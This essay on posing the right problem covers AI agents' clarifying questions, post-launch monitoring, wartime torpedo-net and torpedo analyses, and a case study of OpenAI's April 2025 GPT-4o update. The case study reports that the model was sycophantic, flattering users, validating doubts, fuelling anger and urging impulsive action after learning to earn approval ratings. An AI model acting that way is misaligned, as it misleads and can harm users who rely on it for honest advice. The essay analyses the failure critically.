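Half of the decisive errors had happened by the seventh step, but half of the failures showed no visible sign until about the sixteenth. Many agents kept repairing the wrong fault after the run could no longer succeed. Such runs made up 24 per cent of failed runs but accounted for 39 per cent of the wasted steps. This is a small-scale Type III error, since each repair could be sensible for a fault that the program did not have.

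The models date from 2025, and newer ones may check more, but the finding still affects when an agent should ask. Before asking the user a question, the agent should see whether a file, a test or a command can answer it. That usually takes less effort, and it leaves the user's time for questions only they can answer. Zhao and colleagues also had a second model monitor the runs for failure. Giving it the task's requirements raised the share of false-premise failures it caught from 15 to 32 per cent, so an outside check helps but misses most of them.

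### When the user is wrong about the purpose

An AI system can get a missing detail by asking, because the user knows the answer. But if the user's purpose is mistaken, they may answer clearly and confidently without knowing that their answer leads to the wrong problem. Kimball's engineer, for example, would probably have chosen a method for truncated samples if asked which he preferred.

The first calculation gave asking a value of 9 because it assumed that the user's answer was right. Suppose instead that there is a 30 per cent chance that neither A nor B would serve the user, who doesn't know this, and that acting on either would then be worth −20. The value of asking falls from 9 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) − 1 = 0. Asking is still better than guessing, which is now worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−20) = −3.2.

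None of the clarification experiments tests this situation properly. In each one, the researchers fixed the right answer in advance and gave it to the simulated user as a catalogue of client facts, a reference solution, a registered answer or a full bug report, so the user's purpose was right by design. Trinh and colleagues came closest by planting contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern Californian schools that named schools in the south. In these cases the user is unknowingly mistaken, but the mistake is visible in the materials and has one registered correction.

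The real coding sessions do not fill this gap, because Tang and colleagues could count an episode only if the developer objected, and a developer who is pleased with the wrong feature does not object. In the bug reports, details of the error were more closely linked to success than descriptions of what the program should do. This is weak evidence that purpose matters less, because success meant passing the project's own tests, which already specified what the program should do.

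The evidence therefore supports having the AI system ask questions to fill in missing details, though the gains range from large to none. There is almost no direct evidence that asking helps correct a mistaken purpose.

Asking could still work. The engineer could not have said that his question was wrong, but he could easily have said what each number measured, and that answer would have revealed the mistake. An agent can find such mistakes by asking about the facts behind a request as well as its wording. If asked for "AI to reduce missed appointments", it could ask what happens to a patient who misses one. It could also ask the questions an analyst would ask about any brief, such as what decision depends on the answer, or prompt for objectives the user has forgotten.

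Asking what is meant would be a nuisance on most small jobs. If one request in 50 has a mistaken purpose and the question always reveals it, asking is worthwhile only when catching a mistake saves more than 50 times the effort of asking. Most plans for a hospital's appointments meet that threshold, but most requests to rename a file do not.

Present training methods may discourage AI systems from asking what a task is for. In the experiment with planted gaps, an agent that asked what a report was for would be told that its question was irrelevant and lose 0.1 points. The small model that learned to ask about bugs got less reward for any question whose answer was not in the full report. Both rules make sense for questions about missing details, but they teach an agent to accept the purpose as given.

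Researchers could test the harder case with tools they already have. They could give a simulated client a mistaken brief and true background facts that conflict with it, and have the client reveal those facts only when an agent asks about them. Half of the briefs should be sound, so that an agent that questions everything does not score well. The researchers would count how often an agent uncovers the conflict and raises it with the client, and how many needless questions it asks. A simulated client would not reproduce a real client's reluctance to hear that the request was wrong, so a smaller trial with people would have to follow.

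## Noticing after launch that the problem was wrong

An agent that never questions its user's purpose can deliver exactly what the user asked for, and people may not discover that it solved the wrong problem until they start using the result. A plan that passed every earlier check can fail in the same way. Most teams monitor a system after launch, but usually for other kinds of failure.

### Why ordinary monitoring shows a success

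A team usually tracks the measure its system optimises, along with running costs and technical faults, and investigates when the measure falls. If the team posed the wrong problem, the measure may keep rising while people lose what they wanted. In the hospital example, double-booking nearly doubled the expected number of used slots, but no more of the original patients were seen. A director who saw only a chart of used slots might extend the scheme to every clinic.

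To detect a wrong formulation, the team also has to track an outcome that the objective leaves out. If higher is better for both, the combinations suggest different responses:

| Optimised measure | Outcome left out | What to suspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | The solution works badly |
| Rising | Rising | Nothing yet |
| Rising | Flat or falling | The formulation is wrong |
| Falling | Rising | The measure matters less than the team thought |

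Other events can affect either column. Dunn warns that many outcomes people observe after a policy starts have other causes, so it helps to keep one clinic on the old system for comparison.

### Six hundred ships with torpedo nets

About 600 merchant ships got the anti-torpedo nets described earlier, on a calculation that promised 44 per cent protection, before anyone had enough experience at sea to reconsider. *Safety of Independent Shipping*, a chapter from a study of the anti-submarine war, gives the results for the 25 of these ships that U-boats had torpedoed by January 1944:

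| Nets at the time of the attack | Sunk | Damaged | Undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in use | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| In use | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Unknown | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 12 ships not using nets, 9 sank, or 75 per cent. At that rate, 7.5 of the 10 ships using their nets would have sunk, but only 4 did, so the nets saved the equivalent of 3.5 ships and their cargoes. Morse and Kimball found that fitting the nets had cost about twice that, before any maintenance.

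The nets had worked about as well as the planners expected. They reduced the share of ships sunk by 47 per cent, from 75 per cent to 40 per cent. Better data on how well a net protects a ship would therefore have supported the programme. The reviewers reached a different answer because they asked whether the programme was worth the money, time and cargo space it used, and the labour needed to build and maintain the nets.

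Whether the nets recovered their cost depended mostly on how often U-boats attacked ships that had their nets out. The nets saved about 0.35 of a ship per attack, so it would have taken 20 attacks to recover the value of seven ships, and there were only ten. Even perfect nets would have saved just 7.5 ships.

The sample was so small that, if the nets had made no difference to whether a ship sank, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 19 per cent of the time. Ships in convoy also put their nets out only when an attack seemed likely, and bad weather sometimes prevented it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the nets protected ships at all. The conclusion about cost is more secure, because even if all ten ships would have sunk without their nets, the nets would have saved six ships and cost as much as seven.

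The wider question also had limits. None of the review's three headings covered the lives of the crews, and Morse and Kimball warn elsewhere that a ship's price may differ greatly from its value to a country at war. The answer also varied between ships. Using nets cut a ship's speed by about 17 per cent. A 14-knot ship sailing alone slowed to 11.5 knots, which made it easier for U-boats to catch and multiplied the danger by about 3.5. The nets halved that danger, but the ship was still 1.75 times as likely to sink as it would have been without them. A 10-knot ship was already easy to catch, so slowing down added little danger and it was better off using its nets.

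Individual successes could easily have hidden all this. In January 1944 a torpedo exploded in the nets of the *Triona*, a British merchant ship, south-east of Ceylon, and the ship reached Australia safely. The Anti-Submarine Warfare Division's *South-West Pacific Anti-Submarine Report* (1944), from the Navy Office in Melbourne, described the attack under the heading "Ship saved by Net Defence". No one writes similar accounts of the hundreds of voyages on which a ship carried nets and met no torpedo.

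### A torpedo that solved a smaller problem than expected

Some mistakes in how a problem is posed cannot be found before launch. American submarines used steam torpedoes, which left a visible wake that might warn a target or lead its escorts back to the submarine. The navy introduced an electric torpedo that left no wake but ran at 29 knots instead of 46. Some months later, analysts compared the two torpedoes using four months of attacks by submarines under one command.

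Steam torpedoes had succeeded 1.14 times as often as electric ones against merchant ships, and their wakes had not led to more counterattacks from merchant convoys. The analysts estimated that if every American submarine had carried only electric torpedoes in 1944, the enemy would have lost about 100 fewer merchant ships, probably without saving any American submarines.

The designers had succeeded in building a torpedo without a wake, but the wake was less dangerous than everyone had feared. Morse and Kimball say nobody could have predicted this before trying a wakeless torpedo. The analysts recommended reserving the electric torpedo for use against large warships, where it appeared to be about 1.2 times as effective.

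### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

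OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and to how recent the training data were. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

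Before launch, the update generally looked good in offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on these measures for the same reason it did well in training. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's published specification discourages it.

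Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the good results over their impression and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it knew from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be a better measure, but someone who enjoys constant agreement could stay satisfied for years. The longer account, which followed within days, also dealt with how OpenAI decides to release a model. The company said it would:

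- treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- include tests for sycophancy in its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations

OpenAI also said that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A measure that works well enough for fixing spreadsheets may be harmful when people ask whether to leave their families, so an objective can become wrong after launch without anyone changing it.

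### Whether OpenAI's changes worked

A New York Times investigation published in November 2025 differs from OpenAI's account that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. If that is right, the testers had identified the problem, and better ways of recording their impressions would not have been enough.

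Later measurements suggest that ChatGPT became less sycophantic. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reports OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o to less than 6 per cent for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, it fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. Some users still complained in 2026 that the problem was as bad as ever, but a reporter's five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested that it was not.

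These figures show progress on a fault that OpenAI had already identified and begun to measure, but not whether its new release process would catch a fault that no test covers yet. Better evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because testers were uneasy about a model despite its excellent scores.

### What to watch in place of the score

The team should track an outcome that the system isn't trained on and that managers don't reward. For the hospital, this could be the number of patients who reach the emergency department while waiting for an appointment. For a chatbot, it could be whether people who asked for advice would describe that advice the same way a month later to a friend who knows them well. Such outcomes take longer and cost more to measure than clicks, so the team may have to use a small random sample.

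Complaints can reveal an outcome that nobody thought to track, as when Boston's parents objected to their children's new timetables. But the people a system fails most badly may never complain, and some warning signs look like praise. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025, a month before the update, from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These people said it understood them as no person ever had. A count of complaints would have missed their emails, so someone needs to read the strangest messages, including the grateful ones.

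Workarounds are often more informative than complaints because people keep using them after they have given up on complaining. If the hospital's schedulers keep a private list of patients they refuse to double-book, the list probably reflects something the objective leaves out. A team can look for overrides, spreadsheets that duplicate the official system, and steps that staff routinely skip. Some workarounds only protect old habits, so the team should ask why people use them before changing anything.

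Launch decisions should take experts' unease into account. Testers can write down what bothers them before they see the scores, and the developer can require whoever approves the launch to answer them in writing. Testers can often turn a vague worry into a quick test. If a chatbot feels too agreeable, they could give the old and new versions fifty bad business plans and count how many each one praises. This would take an afternoon, and it might show that the testers were wrong.

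Finally, before launch, the team should schedule a later review of the formulation itself. At that review, people ask whether they would choose the same target today, rather than whether the system is meeting it, as they would at an ordinary review. They also ask who uses the system now and what has happened to the people it affects. Questions tend to be more useful once there is a result to look at, as the late questions to clients in OR-License suggest.

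### Re-solving and unsolving

Dunn writes that problems "do not stay solved", and he distinguishes three ways of correcting an error. In problem resolving (as in "re-solving"), the formulation is sound, and analysts go over the problem again to make the answer more accurate. In **problem unsolving**, they abandon a solution because it rests on the wrong formulation, and go back to work out the right problem. In problem dissolving, they abandon the wrong formulation itself and start again. The last two differ little in practice, since anyone who unsolves a problem also has to give up the old formulation.

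The vocabulary isn't standard. Dunn credits it to Russell Ackoff, but *Problem Dissolving*, a chapter of *Idealized Design*, lists four ways of treating a problem, and unsolving is not among them. Absolution, which is on the list, means ignoring a problem and hoping it goes away. It is probably the most common response when a system scores well but complaints about it increase.

Suppose the hospital finds that its double-booking scheme still leaves sick patients unseen. It could re-solve the problem by predicting missed appointments more accurately, which would make the slots even fuller. To unsolve the problem, it would stop double-booking and ask again what the clinic is for.

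Withdrawing a model is only the first step in correcting a wrongly posed problem. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder, and the strange emails had begun while an earlier version was in use. The rollback removed the worst of the behaviour within days, but OpenAI still had to decide what a good answer to someone in distress would be.

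Georgetown Law describes a five-step process that OpenAI later promised to follow with mental health professionals: define the problem, begin to measure it, validate the approach, reduce the risks, and continue measuring and iterating. A team that repeats only the last four steps is still solving the problem as it was first defined. To correct a wrong definition, someone has to return to the first step, which people tend to treat as finished.

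### What keeps a wrong solution in place

Money already spent makes it hard to admit that a programme was a mistake. The review of torpedo nets handled this well. It recommended fitting nets to no more ships. The cost of the nets on the 590 ships that already had them could not be recovered, so the only question for each of those ships was whether using the nets was worth the upkeep and the loss of speed. For a slow ship it could be, even though the navy should never have bought the nets.

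Contracts can lock in an objective for years. If a hospital pays a software company for each extra slot it fills, the company loses income when the hospital decides that filling slots was the wrong aim. The hospital could avoid being locked in by writing a review date into the contract and agreeing in advance what it would pay to change the objective.

Staff judged by the old measure have a similar reason to defend it. A clinic manager who gets a bonus for full clinics would be arguing against that bonus by questioning the measure. Even without a bonus, a team that has spent a year raising a number may take doubts about it as criticism of its work. Somebody whose pay and reputation don't depend on the measure should lead the review, and managers can promise not to mark anyone down for the period when the organisation is changing its aim.

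The people who notice a fault also often lack the power to fix it. Morse and Kimball describe soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits at two tubs for washing and two for rinsing, although washing took three times as long. An analyst on his first day suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, and on most days the queue disappeared. Any of the soldiers could have had the same idea, but it would have changed nothing unless it reached someone who could rearrange the tubs. That fix left the objective unchanged, whereas a tester who thinks the whole objective is wrong has to persuade someone much more senior. An organisation should therefore name, before launch, the person who can reopen the choice of objective.

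### Making it cheaper to go back

OpenAI could restore an old model in about a day, but the navy could not get its money back for 590 sets of booms and nets. When a launch is easy to reverse, a team can be less certain beforehand. It can make reversal easier by starting with one clinic or a few dozen ships, keeping the old system running, and not deleting data that only the old system needs. But a rollback does not undo the effects the software has already had on people, such as anyone who acted on a chatbot's bad advice on the Saturday before the Monday rollback.

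A written record of assumptions makes a review quicker and harder to evade. Each entry should include a number that would show the assumption is false. The planners of the net programme could have estimated that about 20 ships would have to be attacked with their nets out before the nets paid for themselves. Anyone counting attacks could then have compared the count with that estimate, and the planners might have thought harder about whether so many attacks were likely.

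The record will be incomplete, because people don't write down assumptions they are unaware of making. Dunn cites William Ascher's finding that such assumptions had distorted forecasts of energy demand and employment, an effect Ascher called "assumption drag". A newcomer can therefore help by reading the record at the review and saying what seems to be missing.

### Whether constant reopening prevents any result

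A team that keeps questioning its objective may never finish anything. Staff need time to learn a new system, and one that changes every month can't be evaluated. Dunn notes that the most complicated policy problems have no rule for when to stop collecting information, so someone who wants to delay a decision can always ask for another study.

Reviewing more often also produces more false alarms. If a sound formulation has a 5 per cent chance of looking wrong at each review through bad luck, and the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly reviews is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. With two reviews a year, it is about 10 per cent.

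This is a good argument against reopening the question whenever somebody has doubts, but a scheduled review avoids most of the trouble. Between reviews, the team works on the problem as stated and records any doubts for the next one. It reopens the question early only for a reason it agreed on beforehand, such as serious harm to a user or the discovery that a key number in the record is wrong. The first review should come when enough has happened to learn from. That took a weekend for ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, and much longer for merchant ships, because U-boats seldom attacked them.

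The time spent on a review, like the time spent questioning a brief, should match what is at stake. If the reviewers find no reason to change the formulation, they can close the question until the next review, and people who disagree with the objective know when they can argue about it again.
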